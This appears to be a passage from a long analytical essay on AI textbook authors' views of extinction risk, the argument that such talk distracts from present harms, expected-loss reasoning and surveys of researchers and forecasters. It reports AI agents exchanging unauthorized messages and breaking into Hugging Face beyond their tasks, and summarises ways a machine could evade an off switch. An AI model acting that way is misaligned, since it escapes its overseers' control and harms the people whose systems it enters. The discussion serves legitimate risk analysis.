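Much of Sutton's argument could come from Russell. Its fourth step is close to Russell's premise that greater capability brings greater power, a premise Norvig disputes. Sutton expects machines to displace humans and mostly welcomes it, whereas Wooldridge finds a takeover implausible. Both tell the public not to worry, but if Sutton is right that machines will displace humans, Wooldridge's reassurance is unfounded.

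Sutton called his four steps "clear and sure to happen", which is too confident. If each had a 90 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. The first step also doesn't rule out restraint, since countries phased out ozone-destroying chemicals without a world government.

Some of his language could be read as also welcoming extinction. He told Patel that people should be proud of bringing about a great transition in the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to designed intelligence. *What is the future of AI alignment?*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, reports that he called AI systems our possible "successors" and considered it unethical to treat them as slaves.

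But succession needn't kill anyone. Sutton uses "augmented humans" to mean people whose abilities AI has extended, and a world they ran would still have people in it. He also told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, that people should try to make the future good, and that change should be voluntary, a condition that killing everyone would violate. His view is better described as accepting a loss of human control than as wanting humans dead, though Russell would count that loss as an existential catastrophe.

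Patel objected that we wouldn't happily hand power to a generation of Nazis just because they were human, and that parents can teach their children honesty without planning their careers. He thought developers should try to give AI good values in the same spirit. Sutton asked in reply whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. This reply is weak because people who disagree about nearly everything else can agree that they don't want to be exterminated.

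Sutton also has trouble explaining who would keep the change voluntary. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* covers a May 2025 speech in which he criticized calls to pause AI, limit its computing power or align it with people's goals. He prefers what he calls decentralized cooperation, in which people and machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) reports that the following month he called creating superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good" and said we should change AI's environment, rather than the AI itself, so that it sees cooperation as natural.

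Cooperation works best while each side has something the other needs. Once robots can run the power stations, a machine needs some other reason to cooperate, such as caring about people, and Sutton doesn't want anyone to impose that.

He hopes it will develop through upbringing. In IBM's *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, a Japanese version of an interview, he compares AI systems to children, who learn compassion and fairness from adults who show these qualities. He warns that people who treat AI as an adversary may build systems with every reason to resist. Barto, however, told Brodsky that human reward functions come from mechanisms that evolved over millions of years. A child is born with much of what it needs to care about other people, which a machine would have to get some other way.

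In *The future of AI*, a February talk, Sutton (2026) again opposed centralized control based on fear or safety. He called AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and urged people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) describes the agent he wants to build, which would keep learning after its release and set itself new problems in pursuit of reward. He admits that nobody yet has the reliable continual learning it requires, and he considers large language models a dead end for superintelligence.

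Sutton is calm even though he thinks human-like AI could arrive soon. In March 2025 he put the chance at one in four by 2030 and one in two by 2040.

Sutton and Barto disagree at least as much as Russell and Norvig do. Both think the fears about AI are overblown, but Barto considers alignment unsolved and doesn't want to aim for human-level machines. Sutton is trying to design superintelligence and resists calls to align it.

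### Davis against Bostrom

Ernest Davis of New York University, who joined Marcus in disputing Norvig's claim about AGI, wrote *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge*. He argued against the feared scenario in much more detail in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), a review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the review in March 2015, according to the University of Málaga's *Scientific limitations to the non-scientific idea that super-intelligence will come*.

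Bostrom describes an AI that reaches human-level intelligence, quickly goes far beyond it, and then pursues some harmless-sounding goal at everyone's expense. For example, an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips might make them and then use up the universe's resources checking its count. Davis thought Bostrom's survey of the routes to superintelligence was the best he had seen, but he thought the chapters on its dangers had serious flaws.

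His first objection concerns speed. Bostrom models the growth of a machine's intelligence like this:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how hard the machine is to improve. If the machine does the improving, the result can be Good's intelligence explosion. Davis objects that this treats intelligence as a single number. A machine's speed and memory are numbers, but nobody knows how they relate to intelligence. Without a single number for intelligence, the case for a rapid rise is weaker. He adds that running faster only saves time, because a machine one-tenth as fast can do all the same things in ten times as long.

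*Davis on AI capability and motivation* (MIRI, February 2015) replies that Bostrom himself called the single number a simplification, and that saving time is exactly what makes a fast machine dangerous. A machine that thought a million times faster than a human scientist could do about 115 years of thinking in an hour. A forum post, *Comments on Ernest Davis’s comments on Bostrom’s Superintelligence*, concedes that Bostrom should have considered models with several kinds of intelligence, but its writer would still expect rapid growth unless there were a bottleneck.

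Bottlenecks can greatly limit how much faster thinking speeds up research. Suppose a project takes 100 weeks, 90 of them spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for experiments. A machine that thinks a million times faster does the thinking in under a minute but still waits ten weeks for the experiments, so the project goes only ten times faster. MIRI accepts the principle, giving the example of a discovery that requires building a particle accelerator first. Still, a company that finished every project ten times faster than its rivals would soon outcompete most of them.

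Davis also doubts that more intelligence always brings more power. Bostrom stresses that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans enormous power over other animals. Davis points out that a much larger increase came earlier without any such effect. Elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't rule them, and perhaps a superintelligence wouldn't rule us either.

MIRI answers that a machine could have advantages no animal has, such as enormous speed, so the gap between the abilities of elephants and mice is a poor guide. That is reasonable, but it also weakens MIRI's own comparison with chimpanzees, and Russell and Norvig's with gorillas. If animals are a poor guide, those comparisons can't show that a cleverer machine would dominate us either.

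Davis also complains that Bostrom's machine is practically omnipotent, since it can easily outwit eight billion people who don't want to die. MIRI replies that a machine needn't be omnipotent to have a decisive advantage over humans, just as humans have one over chimpanzees despite the many things humans can't do.

### The admirable dead

Davis's most original argument is about ethics. He thinks understanding human morality is one of the easier problems in AI, whereas Bostrom, as he reads him, treats morality as very hard to build and intelligence as more or less easy. Davis adds that a machine would need to understand morality anyway to manipulate people well. He therefore suggests choosing a group of admirable people who have died, so that the machine can't change their minds, and telling it not to do anything that most of them would have seriously disapproved of.

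Davis offers this as a minimum that would stop a machine from exterminating or enslaving us, not as a complete ethics. He trusts it more than Bostrom's hope that a superintelligence might find a better morality, because it might decide that this morality requires getting rid of humans. He would feel safer with a superintelligence guided by the morality of 1700. But Russell and Norvig's worry about outdated values applies here. Many people whom their contemporaries admired in 1700 accepted slavery, so Davis's rule protects against extinction better than against enslavement.

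Davis wrote that once an AI understands human morality, it is hard to see why getting the AI to follow it would be difficult. MIRI's main reply is that a machine could understand morality without adopting it, just as you can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. The later Hugging Face break-in supports MIRI's reply and makes the difficulty easy to see, because the agents knew they were exceeding their tasks.

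He was equally confident about the off switch. Engineers could hide a device inside a robot that cuts the power or sets off a small grenade when it receives a signal. The forum post lists ways a machine could get around this, such as behaving well until people depend on it too much to switch it off, or building another machine without a switch. A device inside one robot is also less useful against software that runs on many computers at once. Somebody also has to notice in time that the switch is needed, and nobody at OpenAI did before the Hugging Face break-in.

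Another of Davis's precautions has held up better. He wanted conventional, well-understood programs to control power grids and nuclear weapons, with protection against sabotage by AI. That would limit the damage even if nobody reached the switch in time.

Despite his objections, Davis wrote that general AI is potentially dangerous and that he would not object to restrictions that halted research "far short of human intelligence". His model was the Asilomar guidelines, which biologists drew up in the 1970s for experiments that recombine DNA. Such restrictions would be stricter than the prohibition on superintelligence that Russell endorsed in 2025, though Davis said only that he wouldn't object to them, and he didn't expect them to affect any research in the foreseeable future.

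### Seven authors

These seven authors are a selection, and most have made few or no prominent statements about extinction. The table therefore can't show what percentage of textbook authors fear it.

| Author | Textbook | View of extinction | View of present harms | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoham | *Multiagent Systems* | Unknown | Unknown | |
| Leyton-Brown | *Multiagent Systems* | Unknown | Unknown | |
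| Poole | *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* | Unknown | Expects profound psychological, economic and legal effects (with Mackworth) | 2010 |
| Mackworth | *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* | Unknown | Discusses regulation, age-based bans and dangerous users | May 2026 |
| Sutton | *Reinforcement Learning* | Fears are overblown; succession by AI or augmented humans is inevitable | Blames gullible users for believing chatbots' errors; wants better job training | 2025; repeats his case against fear in February 2026 |
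| Barto | *Reinforcement Learning* | Fears are overblown, given sufficient caution | Companies release software without proper safeguards | 2025 |
| Davis | *Representations of Commonsense Knowledge* | Bostrom's scenario is badly argued, but general AI is potentially dangerous | Not discussed in his review | October 2014 |

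## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Sutton and Barto think people fear AI too much. Wooldridge thinks the fear also does harm by crowding out other subjects. In March 2025 he told Bi that when the story of the runaway machine comes up in a serious debate, it tends to "suck all the oxygen out of the room", a phrase he borrowed from a colleague. He said it distracts people from what they should be discussing, which for him includes disinformation and software that monitors workers.

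This is the distraction argument. It has four premises:

1. People have only so much attention, money and legislative time.
2. Talk of extinction uses up a large share of them.
3. Present harms therefore get less than they otherwise would.
4. That loss outweighs whatever the talk achieves.

If all four are true, people should talk about extinction less. Attention is limited, but more attention to extinction needn't mean less for present harms. Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a week about AI, all on present harms. Then extinction becomes news, readers get more interested in AI, and the paper runs thirty stories, twelve of them about extinction. Present harms now make up only 60 per cent of the coverage, but the number of stories about them has risen from ten to eighteen. If the editor had kept to ten stories in the same proportions, only six would be about present harms. We have to look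 at what editors, funders and governments do to know which case is closer to the truth.

### The argument in Noema

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other researchers gave the fullest version of the argument that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. They wrote it for Noema in 2023, soon after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote their essay claiming that AGI was already here. We can't infer Norvig's view of the danger from his coauthor's, because Norvig had signed the statement, whereas Agüera y Arcas argued that extinction by a rogue superintelligence doesn't deserve to be a global priority.

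Richards and colleagues point out that governments pass a limited number of laws each year and academics can't study every risk. People also take cues from each other about what to worry about, so a whole society's attention can settle on one subject. Richards and colleagues object to ranking extinction by AI with climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They don't want research on extinction to stop, and they think some of it, such as work on detecting manipulative behaviour, would be useful now.

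They also claim that putting extinction first may make known harms harder to deal with, but that putting known harms first doesn't make extinction harder to prevent. They argue that any route to extinction passes through *checkpoints*, stages at which people would see the danger growing and could step in. For example, a machine would need people until mining, shipping, chip factories and power stations all ran themselves.

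Checkpoints help only if somebody notices them and is willing to stop. OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging unauthorized messages in late May 2026, but the agents still broke into Hugging Face in July.

The asymmetry is also hard to reconcile with limited attention, since any subject can distract from any other. If a government assigns all twenty of its AI specialists to audit recruitment software, nobody is left to test whether a new model can evade its monitors. Richards and colleagues can avoid this problem if extinction is as unlikely as they think, but then their argument depends mainly on that low probability.

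Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026) argue in *AI's existential crisis* that ordinary people pay for AI and keep it going, so when companies call their own products an existential risk, people should ask for more than the prospect of a richer economy. Someone who fears extinction could make the same demand, so this isn't a reason to stop talking about extinction.

### The share of the news

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* (2024), which responds to the editorial, notes that the subject had recently reached the White House, Downing Street and the European Parliament. By March 2025 Wooldridge thought the debate had calmed after a "slightly hysterical" period.

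The debate resumed in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us*, recalls that the people giving such warnings were a small group when he interviewed them a decade earlier. Now he could quote headlines about human extinction from both the New York Times and the Financial Times. Prospect complained that interviewers believed the industry's warnings too readily and put critics in a "sceptics box". In November, Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had made Wooldridge's complaint in almost the same words.

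These examples make it plausible that extinction took a large share of the coverage for some weeks. Nobody quoted here counted the stories, so the examples don't show how large that share was. They also don't show that stories about present harms became rarer.

### Three experiments

Readers might lose interest in present harms even if newspapers kept covering them. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

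Some participants read five headlines, with short opening texts, about existential threats from AI. Others read five about immediate risks or five about benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be if they happened.

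The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
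| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect. But Hoes and Gilardi tested 69 hypotheses, and about three would have values below 0.05 by chance alone, so they adjusted the values upwards.

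Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction argument. It narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it didn't recur in the larger June experiment. The effect is still plausible, since people who have just read about the end of the world might well find a biased recruitment program less serious. The other changes in ratings of immediate harm are increases, but most are too uncertain to rely on. In June, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had read.

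This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about funding or legislation, because a participant can rate every risk highly but a minister can't fund everything. The control group read no headlines, so the comparison also can't show what happens when an editor drops a story about surveillance to make room for one about extinction.

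In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said only that discussing long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A forum post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, grants that one worry can crowd out another but cites the study as support for generally assuming that claims of crowding out are false. These experiments don't justify that general assumption.

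Extinction may not be the best subject for winning public support for AI regulation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk haven't produced lasting public mobilization. They think people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the danger relates to their own lives. Public concern rises more readily when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If they are right, people who campaign about extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms too.

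### Money and laws

Bi told Wooldridge that existential risk had the dominant share of funding and talent, but he gave no figures. Russell cited estimates to CNN that fewer than 100 people were rebuilding AI on a safer foundation. That gives a very different impression, though it covers only one kind of safety work.

Some grants for work on present harms grew after the risk of extinction from AI became big news in the spring of 2023. In 2021 the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it awarded the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Alex Hanna works, rose from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. That November, ten American philanthropies said they would give more than $200 million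 to work on present harms.

These figures are evidence against the idea that the money stopped immediately. Talk of extinction could still have had an effect, because the grants might have grown more without it, and a foundation can take months to approve a grant.

The evidence from governments is mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which Donald Trump later revoked, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as more extreme risks. At the British government's AI Safety Summit the following month, three of the four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the other covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organizers argued that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with present harms.

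In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) describe how the warnings entered European politics. The president of the European Commission repeated the Center for AI Safety's language about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament. In October 2024 the Commission appointed Yoshua Bengio, a prominent voice on existential risk, to chair a working group on its code of practice for AI. This shows that the warnings had influence, but to prove that they distracted lawmakers from present harms, one would have to identify a protection against those harms that lawmakers would otherwise have passed.

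In September 2026 the chief executives of AI companies addressed the UN Security Council. Delo's commentary *Globalni nadzor nad umetno inteligenco potrebujemo takoj* criticizes the Council's report for leaving out AI's effects on society, the economy and work. The omission is consistent with the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but the Council's job is international peace and security, so it might have left out those effects even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

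A single legislative body can also hear about both present harms and extinction risk. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that its members had a very hard job separating "mundane" issues, such as privacy, algorithmic bias and unemployment, from existential risks. People who work on the issues he called mundane could reasonably worry about legislators hearing them described that way.

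### Eight billion people

Talk of extinction might be worthwhile even if it does draw attention from present harms. Wooldridge acknowledged the reasoning for this when he told Bi that you should start to think about a low probability multiplied by an enormous loss. He was explaining why the idea is popular, and he didn't say what, if anything, was wrong with the calculation.

If p is the probability of extinction and 8 billion people would die, the expected loss is

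p × 8,000,000,000 deaths

This counts only people alive today. It also measures only the size of the problem, and a government needs to know how much good its money would do. Suppose a government has $100 million and would certainly save 2,000 lives by spending it on fixing faulty hospital software. To match that, spending the money on preventing extinction would have to reduce the probability of extinction by 2,000 ÷ 8 billion, or one in four million.

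| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths | Share of the risk that $100 million would have to remove |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 1/400,000 |
| 1% | 80 million | 1/40,000 |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 1/4,000 |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 1/4 |
| One in 100 million | 80 | Impossible |

(The cost and the 2,000 lives are invented.)

If the probability of extinction is 1 per cent, the money should go to reducing that risk if researchers can remove even one part in 40,000 of it. At one in a million they would have to remove a quarter of the risk, which seems a lot to expect, and at one in 100 million the hospital should get the money even if they could remove all of it. The hospital should also get the money at 10 per cent if nobody knows how to reduce the risk at all. The ranking claim can therefore be right about a particular budget even if extinction is fairly likely. For the claim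 to hold whatever the probability, it needs another premise, such as a duty to help people already suffering before preventing possible future deaths.

Most present harms aren't deaths, which makes the comparison harder. We would have to decide how many people must be wrongly refused a job, or watched all day by their employer, for the harm to be as bad as one death.

### Tiny probabilities and invented ones

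Richards and colleagues compare concern about extinction to Pascal's wager. The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because the alternative might be eternal damnation. If the possible loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, which outweighs any earthly concern.

This is a good objection to calculations with infinities, but eight billion is finite. In the table, extinction no longer has the larger expected loss once its probability is low enough. The objection would be stronger against someone who counted trillions of possible future people, because even minute probabilities would then yield huge expected losses.

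They also ask why people who accept the wager don't want to stop all AI research or bomb data centres, and they suspect most researchers don't really believe in the danger. But some people do want drastic measures, and many have signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent can also oppose bombing data centres because that could start a war.

The better objection is that the probabilities may be worthless. Nobody has data that would distinguish a one-in-a-million chance of extinction from a one-in-a-billion chance, yet the expected loss is 8,000 deaths in the first case and 8 in the second. People shouldn't set a budget using a calculation that depends so heavily on a guess.

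But people who warn of extinction rarely give tiny probabilities. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and Prospect reports that Geoffrey Hinton called this "not unreasonable". Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a November 2026 essay by two writers on technology and the environment, objects that such figures look precise and empirical, when people should be examining the pathways to catastrophe and the assumptions behind the arithmetic.

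Bengio had already suggested a way to bring some of those assumptions into the open. He asks people to estimate four probabilities, assuming no significant change in regulation:

- A: within ten years, people will know how to build a superhuman AI that a midsize company could afford.
- B: if so, somebody will deliberately tell it to do something catastrophic.
- C: if so, somebody will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
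- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect humanity.

The approximate risk of catastrophe is then

A × [1 − (1 − B)(1 − C)] × (1 − D)

The middle part is the chance that at least one of B and C happens, assuming they are independent. If A is 50 per cent, B is 20 per cent, C is 50 per cent and D is 90 per cent, the result is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1, or 3 per cent. It falls to 0.3 per cent if D is 99 per cent, and rises to 15 per cent if D is 50 per cent. Two people who disagree only about defences can therefore get results that differ by a factor of fifty.

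The inputs are still guesses, and the result isn't a probability of extinction, because Bengio counts severe damage to democracy as a catastrophe. But it is more useful to argue about whether defences would work than whether the probability is 3 or 15 per cent.

### Russell's acceptable risk

In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, Russell proposes a limit on acceptable extinction risk. He starts from the tolerable chance of a nuclear meltdown, which he puts at one in ten million a year. Extinction is much worse, so he thinks its acceptable chance must be lower, between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He concludes that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

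Those multiples correspond to an actual risk of about one in a thousand a year. That is low compared with the estimates of catastrophe in the same article: 25 per cent from Dario Amodei, 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 per cent from Google's Sundar Pichai. Even Pichai's 10 per cent, spread over ten years, would be about 1 per cent a year, or one million to ten million times Russell's limit.

Russell's limit is lenient if the acceptable chance of a disaster should fall in proportion to the number of deaths. He puts Chernobyl's death toll at about 4,000, so extinction would kill two million times as many people, and the acceptable chance would be one in 20 trillion a year. Russell chose his factor of ten to a hundred by judgement rather than deriving it from the death toll.

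His comparison also works only if somebody can measure the risk. Nuclear engineers can study how often pumps and valves fail and how reactors have behaved. Nobody has comparable data on superintelligence, so nobody could show that a system met the limit.

A limit like this also has to specify whether it applies to each AI system or to all of them together. If a thousand systems each carried a one-in-100-million risk, the total would be about one in 100,000. The limit also leaves out dangers that AI might reduce. A system that added one chance in a million of extinction but removed two in a million by preventing pandemics would fail Russell's test even though it lowered the overall risk.

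### Asteroids and Mars

In 2019, Russell answered a series of dismissals of the risk from superintelligent AI in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. The AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared worrying about it to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that the time to start work depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long a solution will take. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to act. He thought a better comparison was a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

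Richards and colleagues use asteroids to argue the opposite. A large one could wipe out humanity, but governments spend little on preventing this because it's so unlikely, and put their efforts into problems such as clean energy. In Russell's example, astronomers have already seen the asteroid and calculated its path, while Richards and colleagues mean one that nobody has seen. Superintelligence fits neither example well, because nobody has shown that it's coming, but companies are spending heavily to build it.

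Other critics told Russell that people who mention the risks are against AI or overlook its benefits. He asked whether nuclear safety engineers are "against electricity", and added that people who neglect a risk can lose the benefits too. In the two decades from 1991, the world added about a tenth as much net nuclear capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. This example fits Wooldridge's fear of a Hindenburg moment and Russell's fear of extinction equally well.

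Russell responded to the objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity, which Davis also made against Bostrom. He replied that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memories than humans, but humans still decide whether chimpanzees survive.

Russell complained that the sceptics have never explained why superintelligent machines will necessarily remain under human control. That's a fair complaint against anyone who calls the risk negligible. But someone who merely puts present harms first can admit that control might fail and still think the next $100 million would do more good in hospitals. Russell's replies are good reasons to work on extinction risk, but they don't establish how much of the budget it should get.

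### Rules for both dangers

Bengio rejects the choice between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe. He wants a single set of rules, based on human rights, that covers both. Many precautions would serve both purposes. Independent testing could reveal a fatal fault in a car's software or a model's ability to break into other companies' computers. Richards and colleagues expect everyone to agree on keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons. They also want training and software that protect people from manipulation by AI, much as companies already protect their staff from fraudulent emails. Such defences could help against scammers today and perhaps against more capable AI later.

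Other rules reduce one danger but worsen the other. If a company publishes a model for anyone to download, outside researchers can examine it for bias and smaller firms can compete. But criminals can download it too, and the company can't take it back. Bengio would limit access to superhuman systems until somebody has shown they are safe, and would give international organizations control of the most powerful ones. Richards and colleagues fear that restrictions on publishing models would make AI less transparent and protect monopolies.

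A law can also set its threshold too high to help with present harms. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, an October 2026 opinion piece, describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting to the US Congress. The bill would let regulators block the release of a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing $1 billion of damage. Zeteo says this would permit an AI model to kill up to 50 people. That criticism is unfair, because a company can still face other laws when its product kills someone. But the bill would not help a worker rejected by a biased program. If Congress has time for only one AI law, that worker has good reason to call this bill a distraction.

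## How much weight do these authors' opinions deserve?

How much a government should spend on preventing extinction depends partly on how likely extinction is. Few people can estimate that themselves, so they turn to an expert, such as someone who wrote a standard AI textbook. That person can know AI very well and still lack most of what the estimate requires.

### What an expert on extinction would have to know

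To say how likely AI is to kill everyone, a person would need at least four kinds of knowledge:

- how current systems work, including what they do when nobody is correcting them
- how the technology develops, since the machines people fear don't exist yet
- how companies, armies and governments respond when something goes wrong
- how to forecast rare events, including ones that have never happened

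Writing a survey textbook teaches authors a lot about how AI has developed, because they have to read decades of research and decide which parts will last. They also learn the principles of current systems, but not how a company's unreleased model behaved in recent tests. They learn nothing about how ministers or company boards make decisions. AIMA explains probability well, but people get better at forecasting by finding out how their earlier forecasts turned out, and writing a chapter on probability doesn't give them that feedback.

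Norvig learned how large organizations handle problems by working at NASA and Google, so we can't assume that other textbook authors know this.

Some routes to extinction involve sciences other than computer science. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, who has doctorates in both microbiology and computer science, doubts that an AI could easily produce a virus that wipes out humanity. He compares the task to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece makes the whole thing collapse, and says the sequence, temperature and environment all have to be right. Most computer scientists couldn't make this argument with any authority. Xing's expertise is good evidence of how hard the work is for people, but weaker evidence of how hard it would be for a machine much better at biology than he is.

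### Generalists

A generalist who remembers the expert systems of the 1980s has seen a confident prediction fail, so he is less likely to be carried away by the next one. He knows what the fashionable method still does badly, and he has less to lose if it goes out of fashion, because his book covers other methods too.

However, textbook authors may have little contact with the newest systems. Leading companies now publish less of their research, so people outside them may learn about a new ability late. Textbook authors may also be attached to older methods. Russell, for example, expects AI to need some of the ideas he has taught for decades. He may be right, but he would probably be inclined to think so even if he were wrong.

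Long experience in the field can also mislead. Past failures lead people to expect AI to arrive late, but AI researchers have recently had to bring their forecasts forward. When surveyed in 2016, they typically gave 2061 as the year by which there would be an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. By the 2024 survey, the typical answer was 2042.

Critics also often complain that AI experts haven't studied the arguments about safety. That isn't true of Russell and Norvig, who put those arguments in their textbook. It may be true of Wooldridge, who said in 2023 that nobody had given him a plausible scenario, but he may have read published scenarios and found them unconvincing.

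### What AI researchers say

The best-known surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group. Katja Grace has led four of them, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and she defends their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

In 2023 each participant answered one of three questions about extinction, quoted in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The first asked how likely it was that progress in AI would wipe out humanity or leave it disempowered in a "similarly permanent and severe" way. The second asked how likely people's inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome. The third repeated the first question but asked about the outcome happening within 100 years.

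The 1,321 researchers who answered the basic version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some gave very large numbers.

Researchers answered the latest survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the figures. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses for people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. On the basic question, the median had doubled to 10 per cent, and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents answered at least 10 per cent, and 26 per cent answered at least 25 per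 cent.

These figures are strong evidence against the claim that only a few cranks take the danger seriously, but much weaker evidence of how large the danger is.

Most of the people AI Impacts emailed did not reply. The share of everyone it wrote to who would have answered 10 per cent or more could therefore be anywhere from about 5 per cent, if none of the non-respondents would have, to about 95 per cent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is likely, but the replies alone can't rule them out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the methods, warns that such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what AI can achieve. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less in the venues that AI Impacts used.

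The selection of respondents can greatly affect the result. When the organizers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience nearly the same question, the mean answer was 50.5 per cent.

The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so it is about existential risk. Sutton expects machines or augmented humans to take over and mostly welcomes it, so he could give a high number without expecting anybody to die.

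Researchers' answers in the 2024 survey were inconsistent. They gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* by 2042, but an even chance of being able to automate every *occupation* only by 2098. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the 56-year gap makes little sense, and AI Impacts considers the reason for it unclear. If researchers' answers about a technology they work on depend this much on wording, their answers about extinction may be no more consistent.

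Wooldridge's order of priorities seems to be common in his profession. In the survey's questions about the next thirty years, 83 per cent of researchers said AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77 per cent said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46 per cent said so of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In another study, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, just 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. Many researchers who share his priorities also give existential catastrophe a one in ten chance.

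### Superforecasters

*Superforecasters* are people with unusually good records of predicting world events, such as election results. They normally know less about AI than AI researchers do, but they have practice estimating probabilities and finding out whether they were right.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has compared superforecasters with subject experts several times. In its 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 per cent, and experts on the dangers put it at 6 per cent, as Ezra Karger explained in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

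FRI then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and asked them to forecast the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance at 20 per cent, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

In 2026 FRI asked its regular panel about AI directly causing the deaths of more than 10 per cent of humanity, as described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The median answers appear in Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article:

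| Deadline | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| 2050 | 2% | 0.88% |
| 2100 | 5% | 2.4% |

Extinction would kill more than 10 per cent of humanity, so each person's estimate for extinction by AI in the same period should be no higher than these estimates. The experts on this panel therefore seem less worried than those who answered the AI Impacts survey, although that survey also counted disempowerment that kills nobody, and its basic question had no deadline.

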